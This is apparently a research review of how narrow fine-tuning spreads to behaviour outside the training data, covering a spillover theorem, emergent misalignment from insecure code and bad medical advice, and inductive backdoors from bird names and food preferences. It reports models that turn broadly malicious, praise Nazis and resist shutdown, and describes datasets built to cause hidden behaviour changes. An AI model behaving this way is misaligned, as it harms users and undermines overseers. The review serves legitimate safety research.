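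$$\text{Spill}_D = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\|f_{\hat\theta}(x) - f_{\theta_0}(x)\|^2\big]$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the weights before fine-tuning and $\hat\theta$ is the weights after. Spillover includes any change, good or bad, while leakage includes only appearances of the trained behaviour, so a model can have high spillover and low leakage.

Their other main quantity is tangent-space overlap. Each training example has a gradient, and gradient descent moves the weights by adding up multiples of these gradients. The set of all such combinations is the fine-tuning tangent space, $T$. For any direction $v$ in that space, one can ask how much a small movement along $v$ would change the outputs on $D$. The overlap $\gamma$ comes from the direction with the least effect:

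$$\gamma^2 = \min_{v\in T,\ \|v\|=1}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\|J_x v\|^2\big]$$

where $J_x$ contains the gradients of the model's outputs for $x$. If $\gamma$ is large, every direction available to fine-tuning disturbs the evaluation population.

The theorem says that, under some conditions on the smoothness of the model,

$$\text{Spill}_D \ \geq\ \kappa\left(\frac{\gamma\,\|r_0\|}{\sigma_{\max}}\right)^2$$

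Here $r_0$ is the list of differences between the model's original outputs on the training examples and their new targets, $\sigma_{\max}$ is the most those outputs can change per unit of movement in the weights, and $\kappa$ is a constant. The paper also includes a scaling factor for the outputs, which I have set to 1.

The proof multiplies two lower bounds. To close the gaps, the weights have to move by at least roughly $\|r_0\|/\sigma_{\max}$, because each unit of movement changes the training outputs by at most $\sigma_{\max}$. Nearly all of that movement stays inside the tangent space, where each unit changes the outputs on $D$ by at least $\gamma$. Most of the proof deals with nonlinear models, whose gradients change as the weights move. Awasthi and colleagues show that if the edit is small enough, the resulting errors are too small to cancel the spillover.

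In the two-label example, when A is the only training data and B is the evaluation population, $\gamma$ equals $c$, and both $\|r_0\|$ and $\sigma_{\max}$ equal 1. The spillover is $c^2/2$, exactly the amount that the linear form of the bound requires. If the developer adds B to the training data with a target of 0, the tangent space gains a direction that does not affect B. The overlap then falls to zero, and the bound no longer requires any spillover. The theorem is therefore compatible with successful contrast training, but it gives a reason to doubt that training on the desired behaviour alone will confine that behaviour to its label.

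### Why small changes to the weights can still spread

Developers often try to limit side effects by keeping the fine-tuned weights close to the original ones. In the two-label example, a penalty on the size of the update makes the update smaller without changing its direction, so it reduces the intended change in A and the side effect on B by the same proportion. If the penalty halves the change in A, it also halves the change in B, which is still a fraction $c$ of the change in A.

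Awasthi and colleagues tested such a penalty on a small network with one attention layer, the component that lets a language model relate different parts of its input. The penalty substantially reduced how far the weights moved, but spillover remained large when the overlap was large. *The Geometry of Narrow Fine-Tuning Degradation* reports that models whose weights moved similar distances can differ widely in how well they keep their broader abilities. Measuring that distance is therefore a poor substitute for testing the model on other prompts.

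In their main experiment, Awasthi and colleagues trained small models on 5,000 examples drawn from two artificial populations of inputs. Inputs from each population lay near a six-dimensional subspace, and the researchers varied how many of the six directions the populations shared. They then fine-tuned each model on 32 examples from one population, with altered targets, and measured the spillover, meaning the change on the other population. As the number of shared directions increased from zero to six, average spillover rose from 0.0026 to 0.1555 in a linear model and from 0.0062 to 0.1493 in the attention model.

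A further experiment tested whether distance between inputs could explain the results. The researchers kept the populations' means the same but spread the evaluation inputs more widely, which put them farther from the fine-tuning examples on average. Spillover increased, so distance alone does not protect an input. The test is imperfect, though. In a linear model the gradient is the input itself, so stretching the inputs also lengthens their gradients and automatically increases spillover. The subspace experiment is better evidence, because the average squared distance between the two populations is the same whether they share no directions or all six.

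### How far the theorem reaches

These experiments differ considerably from the training of a chat assistant. The theorem assumes squared loss, whereas language models normally train on cross-entropy. It also assumes few training examples. Each new example can add directions to the tangent space, and since $\gamma$ depends on the least disruptive direction, it tends to shrink as the dataset grows. For language models, this becomes a problem after only a few examples, because the theorem counts every output separately. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a single 100-token reply has ten million outputs. A model with a small $\gamma$ may still have substantial spillover, because fine-tuning may move the weights in a much more disruptive direction than the one that sets the bound.

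The theorem also requires the model to behave almost linearly during fine-tuning, so that its gradients stay roughly constant. Some evidence suggests that large models can meet this requirement. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) describes fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on financial sentiment analysis for up to 50 passes through the data. At reasonable learning rates, the cosine similarity between the table of gradient inner products and its original version stayed at about 0.998 to 0.999. But a narrow condition may depend on small differences between large inner products, and those differences could change substantially with little effect on the overall similarity.

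Awasthi and colleagues tested only linear models, two-layer networks and the small attention model, and they say that more detailed study is needed to confirm the explanation in real language models. For now, the theorem is a good reason to expect spillover from a few one-sided examples, but it doesn't predict how much a particular persona's behaviour will spill over.

### Similar meanings and similar gradients

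The calculation suggests that spread depends on similar gradients, whereas the simple form of the pretraining view attributes it to similar meanings. Labels with similar meanings often have similar gradients, and this is probably part of the reason the gradients for "playful" and "whimsical" are similar. But gradients also depend on the rest of the prompt, the reply and the current weights. This could explain why, when Zhao and colleagues taught a model to give harmful advice under a meaningless session number, the advice spread so readily to other prompts, since the model could use many of the same weights to produce it there.

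*GradientSpace* (2025) compared 500 pairs of sentences by the similarity of their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent text, and by the similarity of their LoRA gradients in Llama 2 7B. The two measures correlated poorly. The experiment did not involve labels or conditional behaviours, and embeddings capture meaning only imperfectly, but the result is a reason not to choose contrast examples by meaning alone.

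Subject matter can also be a poor guide to where a trained behaviour will spread. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model broadly harmful. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) separates a prompt's topic from its task, and reports that harmful behaviour spread more strongly to prompts with the same task as the training data than to prompts with the same topic. A developer who trains a persona on cooking instructions might therefore need to check whether it appears in bicycle repair instructions before checking essays about food.

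Gradients can also help trace such behaviour back to the training examples behind it. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) tests whether insecure-code training examples can be identified by how closely their gradients match those of the fine-tuned model's harmful answers on other subjects. The score was 0.865 for a Mistral model and 0.604 for a Qwen model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The link is clear in the Mistral model but weak in the Qwen model, so gradient similarity at a single point in training leaves much of the spread of harmful behaviour to other subjects unexplained.

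The calculation also doesn't identify what two prompts share inside the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that broad misalignment fell from 27.7% to 0.0% when a small set of directions that existed before fine-tuning was removed from the model's internal activity throughout fine-tuning. Removing the same directions from the weight gradients left misalignment at 26.6%. This is consistent with the inner-product formula, because the remaining parts of the gradients can still overlap and produce the same activity. It suggests that deleting a suspect direction from each training step may fail to prevent a behaviour even when that direction matters to it.

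Some spillover has little to do with the behaviour a developer is teaching. Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned three models on data that resembled their trait-training sets but was designed to teach no trait. In Qwen3.5-9B, this shifted the model's traits about half as much as the typical side effect of training a real trait. They suggest that almost any fine-tuning may undo some of the character that earlier training gave the model. A developer who finds a change under unlabelled prompts should therefore compare the model with one fine-tuned on neutral replies in the same format, because some of the change might have happened whatever the label or behaviour.

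## Why the general behaviour is often easier to learn than the conditional one

Overlapping gradients make some spread unsurprising, especially between labels as close as "playful" and "whimsical". It is harder to see why training on insecure code should lead a model to recommend that AIs enslave humans, as Betley and colleagues found in 2025 in the original experiment on emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 requests for simple Python code, each paired with code containing a security flaw that the reply did not mention. When they asked neutral questions about other subjects, the model sometimes expressed admiration for Nazis or gave dangerous advice. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions selected for their interesting results, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

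*Emergent Misalignment* (Evans, 2025) describes two controls. Training on secure code produced no misalignment, and training on insecure code that the user had requested for a stated reason produced almost none. The flawed code alone therefore can't explain why the misalignment spread. It seems to matter that the reply harms an unsuspecting user, which is something a malicious assistant would do.

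Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict the broad effect. Evans told 80,000 Hours that the survey was small and that respondents did not know the team had found anything surprising. The survey is decent evidence that researchers had poor intuitions about narrow training, though a surprising effect can still follow a regular pattern.

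### Teaching bad medical advice and nothing else

Soligo and colleagues asked why a model trained on one kind of harm becomes harmful in general, when a narrower rule would fit the same data. After ordinary fine-tuning on about 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, their model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

In their first attempt to train a narrow model, they mixed good advice on other subjects into the training data. The model still became broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. General misalignment reached zero only with about twelve parts good advice to one part bad, and at that ratio the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

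A KL penalty worked much better. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each medical question, with its right and wrong answers, as a closely parallel example in another domain such as finance. They then trained on the bad medical advice while holding the model to its original output probabilities on the parallel examples:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{med}}(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{other}}}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(M_\theta(x), M(x))\big]$$

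Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{med}}$ is the cross-entropy loss on the medical examples, $M$ is the original model, $M_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best narrow model gave bad medical advice 65% of the time and gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. Narrowness rose from roughly 20 percentage points to 65.

Some models trained with a weaker penalty also gave no misaligned answers to general questions. But when the researchers multiplied the trained weights by a larger factor, these models became broadly misaligned, so they had learned the general behaviour too weakly for ordinary testing to detect. Models trained with a stronger penalty did not become broadly misaligned in this test, and the researchers used those for their comparisons.

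When the researchers then removed the penalty and continued training on the medical examples alone, the models became broadly misaligned again. The medical data did not require this, since a model could in principle have kept the narrow rule and still improved at giving bad medical advice.

### Efficiency and stability

To find out why training drifted back, the researchers compared pairs of narrow and general solutions in three forms. The simplest was a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers added to the model's internal activity at one layer for every prompt. The other two were LoRA adapters of rank 1 and rank 32. All three acted on layer 24 of a 48-layer model.

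Efficiency is how low a loss a solution reaches for a given size of its parameters. To measure it, the researchers multiplied each trained solution $\theta$ by a range of factors $\alpha$ and plotted

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{med}}(\alpha\theta) \quad \text{against} \quad \|\alpha\theta\|$$

The narrow solutions typically had to be larger than the general ones to reach their lowest loss. Even at its best size, each narrow solution had a higher loss on the medical training data than the general solution of the same form.

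Stability is how slowly the loss rises when noise disturbs the parameters. If $x$ is a steering vector or one of the two LoRA matrices, and $y$ is random noise at right angles to it, the disturbed version is

$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\;x + \varepsilon\,y$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.6$, for example, $x'$ keeps 80% of the original and adds 60% of the noise. If $x$ and $y$ have the same length, so does $x'$, so any damage comes from a change of direction. The narrow solution's performance deteriorated faster than the general one's for the steering vector and for both LoRA ranks.

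The difference in size fits the earlier two-label example, where holding one label fixed while changing a similar one required a longer update. But that longer update met its target exactly, so the example can't explain why the narrow solutions also had a higher loss.

The general behaviour may be easier to learn partly because models are unusually sensitive to the general direction. Soligo and colleagues found that this direction affected predictions on pretraining text more than the narrow direction did. The general solution also moved the model's outputs about twice as far from the original as the narrow solution did, measured by KL divergence. This is expected on non-medical questions, because the penalty trained the narrow model not to move there. On medical questions, where no penalty applied, it suggests that a small push along the general direction has large effects.

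Behaviour that is stable against noise can still be changed by further training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) nearly eliminated the broad misalignment of a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code by training it further on about 120 examples of secure code. Such quick recoveries need careful interpretation, because *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that one apparently immediate recovery was largely due to differences in response length between the harmful and harmless training data. When the lengths were equalised, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

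### The cost of a gate

One explanation for the higher loss is that a model that gives bad advice only on medical questions has to distinguish them from other questions, and it will sometimes do this wrongly or with low confidence. A model that gives bad advice on everything doesn't need to make this distinction.

Cross-entropy loss penalises a gate's mistakes heavily, because the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the training reply. Suppose, to simplify, that each reply is a single choice between good and bad advice. A model without a gate assigns bad advice a probability of 0.9. A model with a gate assigns it 0.9 when the gate is open and 0.01 when the gate is closed.

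| Model | Probability of bad advice on medical questions | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 0.9 on all | 0.105 |
| Gate 95% open on every question | 0.856 on all | 0.156 |
| Gate closed on 2% of questions | 0.9 on 98%, 0.01 on 2% | 0.195 |

A gate that fails to recognise one medical question in fifty almost doubles the loss compared with having no gate. Training would therefore favour the model without a gate, even though every training example is medical and a perfect gate would not add to the loss.

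The conditional behaviour may be harder to learn because the model has to recognise which questions are medical. An obvious objection is that language models already do this very well. A model could also give bad answers to borderline questions, such as dental ones, without coming anywhere near praising Nazis. The usual reply is that even slight doubt increases the loss. A question about jaw pain might be medical or dental, and a model that gives some weight to both possibilities will be a little less confident in the bad answer. If this is right, the conditional solution should have the most extra loss on the questions that are least clearly medical. Measuring the loss on those questions would test this fairly directly, which comparing average losses can't do.

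The narrow solution's higher loss might instead come from the penalty, which held the model to its original answers on questions that closely resembled the medical ones. Some of that restraint probably carried over to medicine, which could raise the loss even if the gate always worked correctly. The return to general misalignment after the penalty was removed doesn't show which explanation is right, because both predict it.

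Narrow solutions exist, so the model must be able to represent the condition. The steering vector shows this especially clearly, because it adds the same numbers for every prompt and so can't detect medical questions by itself. Its effect can depend on the subject only if later layers already process medical and non-medical questions differently. The model had learned this distinction in pretraining, and the KL penalty led fine-tuning to use it.

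### A change of character

A related explanation is that training refines a character the model can already simulate. Evans argues that each step of training on insecure code can improve the model's predictions by making the assistant slightly more malicious. Making it more malicious only in some contexts would also improve them, but no example in the data penalises the general change.

Wang and colleagues found evidence for this account in GPT-4o's internal activity. They compared the model before and after fine-tuning using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into features people can try to interpret. One feature, which responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, became more active in the misaligned models. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

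The bad character evidently doesn't have to come from a model prompted to write the training data. Researchers often produce bad advice by giving another model a short instruction to be subtly harmful, and the fine-tuned model may simply recover that instruction from the replies. But Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment with reinforcement learning, in which the model received only a score for incorrect answers and had no harmful replies to imitate. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found some broad misalignment after training on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, and more when they used the most downvoted answers.

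The character explanation accounts less well for the unevenness of the effect. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave fine-tuned models 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations. For each prompt, they measured how far the original model's internal activity was from its average on the fine-tuning prompts. Answers became less harmful as this distance grew, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07.

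The −0.73 figure probably overstates the strength of the relationship, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 neighbouring prompts and chose the layer that gave the best result. For the three advice datasets, open-ended prompts also tended to lie closer to the training data, which might explain part of their pattern. The insecure-code dataset did not have that problem and still showed the fall with distance.

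When a system prompt told models to be evil, the correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.08 over four models, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning on insecure code. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil persona. But the correlations varied a lot between models. For one of the four, the evil prompt and the fine-tuning gave almost the same correlation, −0.66 and −0.65.

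Li and colleagues also dispute the finding by Soligo and colleagues that different harmful datasets lead to the same internal direction. In Olmo, an open model, the directions from medical and financial advice were similar, with an average cosine of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated, at −0.04. Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. Datasets seem to share a direction when they are written in a similar style. Style also affects how far the harm spreads, since putting the same content in code format rather than advice format cut broad misalignment by about half.

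The general solution's effects fade as prompts become less like the training data, much as the inner-product calculation would suggest. It is easier to learn than a sharp boundary around medicine, but a developer shouldn't expect it to affect every prompt equally.

### When the narrow behaviour comes first

The general behaviour can appear late in training, which suggests that it is not always easier to learn. Schreiber and Goldstein tested 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. They counted a model as emergently misaligned if training on insecure code made it significantly worse than training on secure code. Only two of the 12 met this standard in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. In runs that became misaligned, the model had learned on average 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint where they detected no broad effect.

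The result was very different for medical advice, where all 12 models became broadly misaligned, on average after learning only 39% of the task. Stopping early never prevented this without losing more than 10% of what the models had learned. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that their general test covers harm and safety, and medical advice directly involves both. Some of the early misalignment may therefore be the trained behaviour itself in a slightly different setting.

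It is also uncertain whether misalignment appears late in the coding runs. Evans reports that the gap between models trained on insecure and secure code was visible very early, and that misalignment rose gradually along with the insecure code. A checkpoint with no significant difference may still have a small one. Wang and colleagues saw their persona feature become more active when only 5% of the training data was harmful, although the misalignment score was still zero. Early stopping may therefore end training after the model has begun to learn the general behaviour, while that behaviour is still weak.

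Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution another way, by varying how the learning rate rose and fell during training on risky financial advice. No schedule produced a model that was clearly better aligned at the same or a lower training loss. In most of their other experiments, too, models with lower loss on the harmful data were more broadly misaligned. The schedule search covered only one model and one dataset, but it supports the view that training rarely finds the narrow solution by chance.

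### What narrow data leave open

Evans's point about the lack of opposing examples applies to any narrow training data. *Narrow finetuning is different* calls this problem underspecification, because the loss does not depend on how the model behaves outside that data.

This explains why the model can learn the general behaviour, but not why training tends to produce it, since a conditional rule would fit the same data. There must be another reason, such as the efficiency that Soligo and colleagues measured. If underspecification matters, contrast examples should limit this kind of spread too. Evans describes a version of the original experiment in which the model learned to write insecure code only after a trigger, and its broad misalignment then appeared only with the trigger.

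Even a few ordinary examples can help. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on bad medical advice with several safeguards (*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, 2025). The selected examples in the table were ordinary replies to which an aligned model assigned a much higher probability than misaligned models did.

| Training | Misaligned answers to general questions | Misaligned answers to medical questions |
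|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| KL penalty on the medical data itself | 1.6% | 35.8% |
| 5% random ordinary examples | 4.4% | 52.0% |
| 5% selected ordinary examples | 1.5% | 52.4% |

The KL penalty also reduced the intended behaviour because it applied to the medical examples. Soligo and colleagues avoided this by penalising changes only in other domains. Mixing in ordinary examples worked, whereas Soligo and colleagues failed to get a narrow model by mixing in good advice. These results may not conflict, because the studies used different data and a 4.4% rate would still count as emergent misalignment. Each figure from Kaczér and colleagues also comes from a single run on a small set of general questions. Such a test could miss conditional misalignment, in which harm appears only when a prompt contains cues from the training data.

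### Traces on unrelated text

Narrow training also changes how a model processes text that has nothing to do with the training data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 fine-tuned models. They ran each one and its original on 10,000 random web texts and compared the activity in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens. If $h_j(x)$ is the activity at token $j$ of text $x$, the average difference is

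$$\bar{\delta}_j = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - h_j^{\text{original}}(x)\big]$$

The researchers translated this difference into words. They also added it to the model's activity to see what the model would write. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the words included "stocks" and "investments", though the web texts were not about finance. An AI agent with access to these results identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of the models after at most five exchanges with them. An agent without the results did so for only 39%, even with 50 exchanges.

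Minder and colleagues suspect the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns finance, a model can lower its loss by representing finance all the time, without detecting the subject first. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activity along $\bar{\delta}_j$ with the original model's activity. Loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models tested. On ordinary web text it fell in two of them, which suggests the constant signal had been making predictions worse there. The third model had changed so much overall that the test was hard to interpret.

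Mixing in unrelated text mostly removed the traces. Even one unrelated text for every ten training texts made a large difference, although it also made one model learn the intended facts less well.

Of these 33 models, 20 had learned false facts from generated documents, and none had learned to restrict a behaviour to a label. *Narrow finetuning is different* reports that models trained on false facts sometimes mentioned them in only loosely related conversations, so the effect can appear in the output.

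It is less clear how far the finding extends to commercial models. Minder and colleagues found few or no traces after broad chat training, and weaker traces after training on a wider domain. But some commercial training is narrow, as *Narrow finetuning is different* acknowledges, because companies let customers fine-tune finished models on their own data. A customer who fine-tunes a model on a few thousand playful replies has more reason to worry about these traces than a developer who mixes the same replies into broader training data.

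## How associations from pretraining widen or redirect a narrow behaviour

Fine-tuning can also bring out behaviour that appears nowhere in the examples, because the model already associates it with something that does. Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025), some of whom had discovered emergent misalignment, studied this with harmless data in *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 208 requests to name a bird species, each answered with a nineteenth-century name that people no longer use. After three passes through the data, the model acted as if it were still the nineteenth century, even when nobody had mentioned birds. It described the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and said there were 38 US states.

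The bird names come from an 1838 book, but the model's output put the number of US states at 38, which was correct only from 1876 to 1889. The model had therefore not simply adopted the book's date. Betley and colleagues think it may have learned a loose set of characters and habits that have only the 19th century in common.

They found a similar effect when they trained a model to name Israeli foods when asked for a dish. The model then gave partisan pro-Israel answers to political questions. Using a sparse autoencoder, they found that training had strengthened features related to Israel in general but not features related to Israeli food. The model therefore seems to have learned more about Israel in general than about its food, even though the training had tied the Israeli answers to requests for a dish.

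### Why the century came with the birds

Betley and colleagues explain the bird result by comparing two things the model could have learned. Let $G$ be a general nineteenth-century persona, and let $N$ be a narrow one that appears only when someone asks about birds. After training on data $D$, the odds between them are

$$\frac{P(G \mid D)}{P(N \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid G)}{P(D \mid N)} \times \frac{P(G)}{P(N)}$$

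Both personas are equally likely to produce old bird names, so $P(D \mid G)$ and $P(D \mid N)$ are equal and the data don't favour either one. The outcome then depends on $P(G)/P(N)$, or how much more easily the model can adopt one persona than the other. GPT-4.1 was trained on a lot of writing by nineteenth-century authors, and presumably none by anyone who writes like a Victorian only when asked about birds. Training a LoRA on 208 examples probably does little to build a new persona, so the model uses the one it already has. Betley and colleagues present this explanation as speculation and suggest checking it by measuring the size of the two solutions, as Soligo and colleagues did for bad medical advice.

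Under the formula, enough contrary examples could outweigh the prior odds. Suppose those odds favour the general persona by 1,000 to 1, and a developer adds modern answers to questions about other subjects, each ten times as likely under the narrow persona as under the general one. Three such examples make the personas equally likely, and six favour the narrow one by 1,000 to 1. Real training is much messier, but on this account an association makes a narrow condition harder but not impossible to learn.

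The bird and dish experiments are good evidence that pretrained associations affect how far a behaviour spreads. They are weaker evidence that these associations predict the direction in which the model's other behaviour will change, because Betley and colleagues explained the results afterwards and offer no general way to predict them. The bird experiment doesn't test the much stronger claim that associations override training examples that contradict them, because none of its 208 examples contradicted the nineteenth-century persona.

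### How far the behaviour spreads

The bird effect is much weaker in some other models. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) note in *Homeopathic Learning* that the original researchers found a much smaller effect in one open model and no significant effect in Qwen3-8B. When Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma-3-4b-it on 600 examples of old bird names, at most 10% of answers to general questions showed a nineteenth-century persona. These models are small and may have a less developed idea of the period or a weaker link between it and the birds.

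Other data can produce a nineteenth-century persona more reliably. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for ordinary-looking datasets that change a model's behaviour in ways a reader of the data wouldn't expect. They found 6,575 datasets, each with about 150 examples, for eight target behaviours, including this persona. During the search, they tested the datasets on Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model. When they trained five other models on the same data, 72% of the datasets raised the target behaviour in all five, as did 85% of those for the nineteenth-century persona.

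These effects often appeared at modest rates, even when the rates were clearly above the original model's, and some did not reappear when the researchers trained on the same dataset again. The least predictable effects also transferred least well to other models. Among datasets whose effect none of three AI auditors could identify, 53% worked in all five other models, compared with 84% of those the auditors got right. This pattern roughly fits the pretraining view, since an effect that depends on a widely shared association should be easier both to guess and to reproduce.

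*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* reported that the spread of harmful behaviour depends more on a prompt's task than on its topic. The researchers combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising), then fine-tuned a model on harmful responses from each of the 12 combinations and tested it on all of them. Harm spread easily between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both let the model tell the user what to do. An earlier version of the paper, *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer*, calls what such prompts share "functional structure".

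The same researchers then built an artificial language in which they controlled the similarity of subjects and tasks. Each prompt was a sequence of hidden steps, and the task determined which steps belonged in the answer. Every task had two valid answers, such as the first step or the last, and the researchers arbitrarily called one misaligned. They trained a small model from scratch, taught it to give the aligned answers, and then fine-tuned it on misaligned answers for one combination of subject and task. Again, the change depended more on similarity of task than of subject. The artificial answers had no moral content, so a malicious character can't explain the pattern.

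Across six artificial tasks, misalignment also spread further to other subjects when the model had learned the task well beforehand. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* suggests that a model may use the same internal steps for a well-learned task whatever the subject, so changing those steps for one subject changes them for the others.

The researchers also varied the share of misaligned answers in pretraining, from 32.5% to 100%. On the easiest task, the spread to other subjects after fine-tuning stayed between 15% and 18%. On the hardest, it rose from about 7% to 15%. As a share of the rate in the trained combination, it rose from 20% to 37%, so stronger uptake alone doesn't explain the increase. Most experiments on associations can only infer what a model learned in pretraining, but this one changed it. However, the change was to the model's exposure to one kind of answer,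 which is simpler than a link between a food and a country's politics. The results also don't show how pretraining affects the direction of the spread, because the tests looked for only one kind of change.

The format of the data also matters. Li and colleagues also compared internal directions in Qwen2.5-32B, and found an average cosine of 0.80 between the directions for bad medical advice and for unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The cosine between the directions for the medical advice and for the same advice rewritten as code was only 0.46. If this carries over to bird names, the nineteenth-century persona should appear more readily in answers to other short questions than in an edited paragraph, for example.

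### Which way the behaviour changes

A better test of direction is to predict it before training. Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, did this with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Terry trained one copy of the model on 98 examples to name teams from coastal US states as its favourites, and another on 99 examples to name teams from the American South. Every example had the same question, with only a team as the answer. Terry expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the Southern model more conservative.

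Terry then asked the original model and both fine-tuned models nine questions, chosen in advance, about subjects such as abortion, immigration and the two main parties. The models had to answer with a single digit from 0 to 9. Terry recorded the probabilities of the five most likely answers, which shows a shift even when the top answer stays the same. The original model put more than 95% of its probability on one digit for eight of the nine questions. The fine-tuned models spread their probability much more widely, and on some questions their answers were centred several points away from the original's.

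But the two models mostly changed in the same ways. Both became more supportive of the right to bear arms, which is usually a conservative position, and of abortion, which is usually a liberal one. Both sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1, while the original model almost always gave 9. Neither had a clear overall political leaning.

This counts against a simple account in which the associations of the training answers decide the direction. Let $g$ be the part of the change that the two models share and $d$ the part that depends on the region. On any question, the changes are then

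$$s_{\text{coastal}} = g + d, \qquad s_{\text{Southern}} = g - d$$

The simple account predicts a large $d$ with opposite political effects, and a $g$ near zero. Terry found that $g$ was usually larger. Most of the change must therefore have come from something present in both datasets, such as the question or the blunt format of the answers.

Terry suggests that the models may mainly have learned to express opinions. The original model tended to say that, as an AI, it had none, whereas the answers in the training examples named a favourite without hesitation. The models may also have become less coherent. When Terry asked them to explain their most extreme ratings, they sometimes contradicted themselves or said they had meant another number, and the coastal model explained one rating with a remark about taco ingredients. Training a third model to name a favourite colour would help show how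 much of the change was related to sport.

The experiment is also a fairly weak test of the association. Many Southern states are on the coast, and many Southern teams play in liberal cities. Terry did not report whether the original model linked these teams with either side of politics. If the link was weak, $d$ would be small even if associations usually determine direction. Israeli food is tied to a single country, and asking about that country's politics is a much closer test than asking a supposed baseball fan about abortion. The sports result therefore limits what a developer can predict from a plausible stereotype, but it doesn't show that the dish result was a fluke.

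Hunter and colleagues tried to predict the direction of change across many more traits. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 how strongly 24 traits go together in people, and used its answers to predict how training one trait would change the others. The rank correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.32, rising to 0.41 for the pairs of traits most closely linked in people. Some predictions were badly wrong. For example, training models to be cooperative made them less agreeable and less caring towards users, and more willing to comply with harmful requests. When asked to predict their own changes, the models got the direction right 60% of the time, compared with 64% for the best set of Claude's forecasts.

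The same data suggest that a mutual link between two traits is too simple an explanation. If training a model to be spiteful changes its reasoning style because the two are linked, training the reasoning style should change spitefulness by a similar amount. But the rank correlation between the effects in the two directions was only 0.18 after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 0.56 after reinforcement learning. Gradient similarity between two prompts can't be the whole explanation either, because an inner product of gradients is the same in both directions. Even if the link is mutual, uneven training strength and traits already near the top of the scale could make the effects unequal.

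People seem to be poor at predicting which behaviours a dataset will produce. Ye and colleagues showed 64 of their datasets to machine-learning researchers and asked which of eight behaviours each would produce. Among the 21 researchers who passed an attention check, 63% of answers named a behaviour that the dataset did produce, compared with 50% expected from guessing. The AI model GPT-5.6 scored 86% on the same datasets, but often by predicting that the fine-tuned model would resist being shut down, which two-thirds of the datasets caused. The search had also favoured datasets whose effects were hard to guess, so the effects of ordinary fine-tuning data may be easier to predict. A developer could reasonably use such forecasts to choose what to test, but not as a reason to skip other tests.

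### When examples contradict the association

To test whether an association can override contrary examples, Clarke and colleagues tied the old bird names to a user. Each request that received an old name began with "Michael:". In the contrast examples, the request began with "James:" or "Alice:", and the answer was a bird name still in use. The researchers then asked ten general questions, such as how many states the US has and how nations should manage immigration, and an AI judge decided whether each answer showed a nineteenth-century persona.

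The contrast examples made the persona much more common for Michael. With 600 old names alone, Qwen3-8B showed it in 8.1% of answers to him. Adding 20,000 contrast examples raised the rate to 71.9%, and Gemma reached 77.3%. For James and Alice, the average stayed at or below 6.1%. More training alone doesn't explain the rise, because a Gemma model trained on the same number of examples for the same number of steps, but with only 100 old names, reached 7.7%.

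The contrast examples worked best when they closely resembled the examples with the label. The first three rows of the table come from models trained on 200 old names and 4,800 contrast examples. The last row comes from separate runs of various sizes.

| Contrast examples | Persona for Michael, Qwen3-8B | Persona for Michael, Gemma-3-4b-it |
|---|---|---|
| Modern names for the same birds | 60.1% | 74.3% |
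| Other modern bird names | 41.0% | 45.7% |
| Names from the same old book, still in use | 39.8% | 32.0% |
| Ordinary instructions and answers | at most 0.5% | at most 0.5% |

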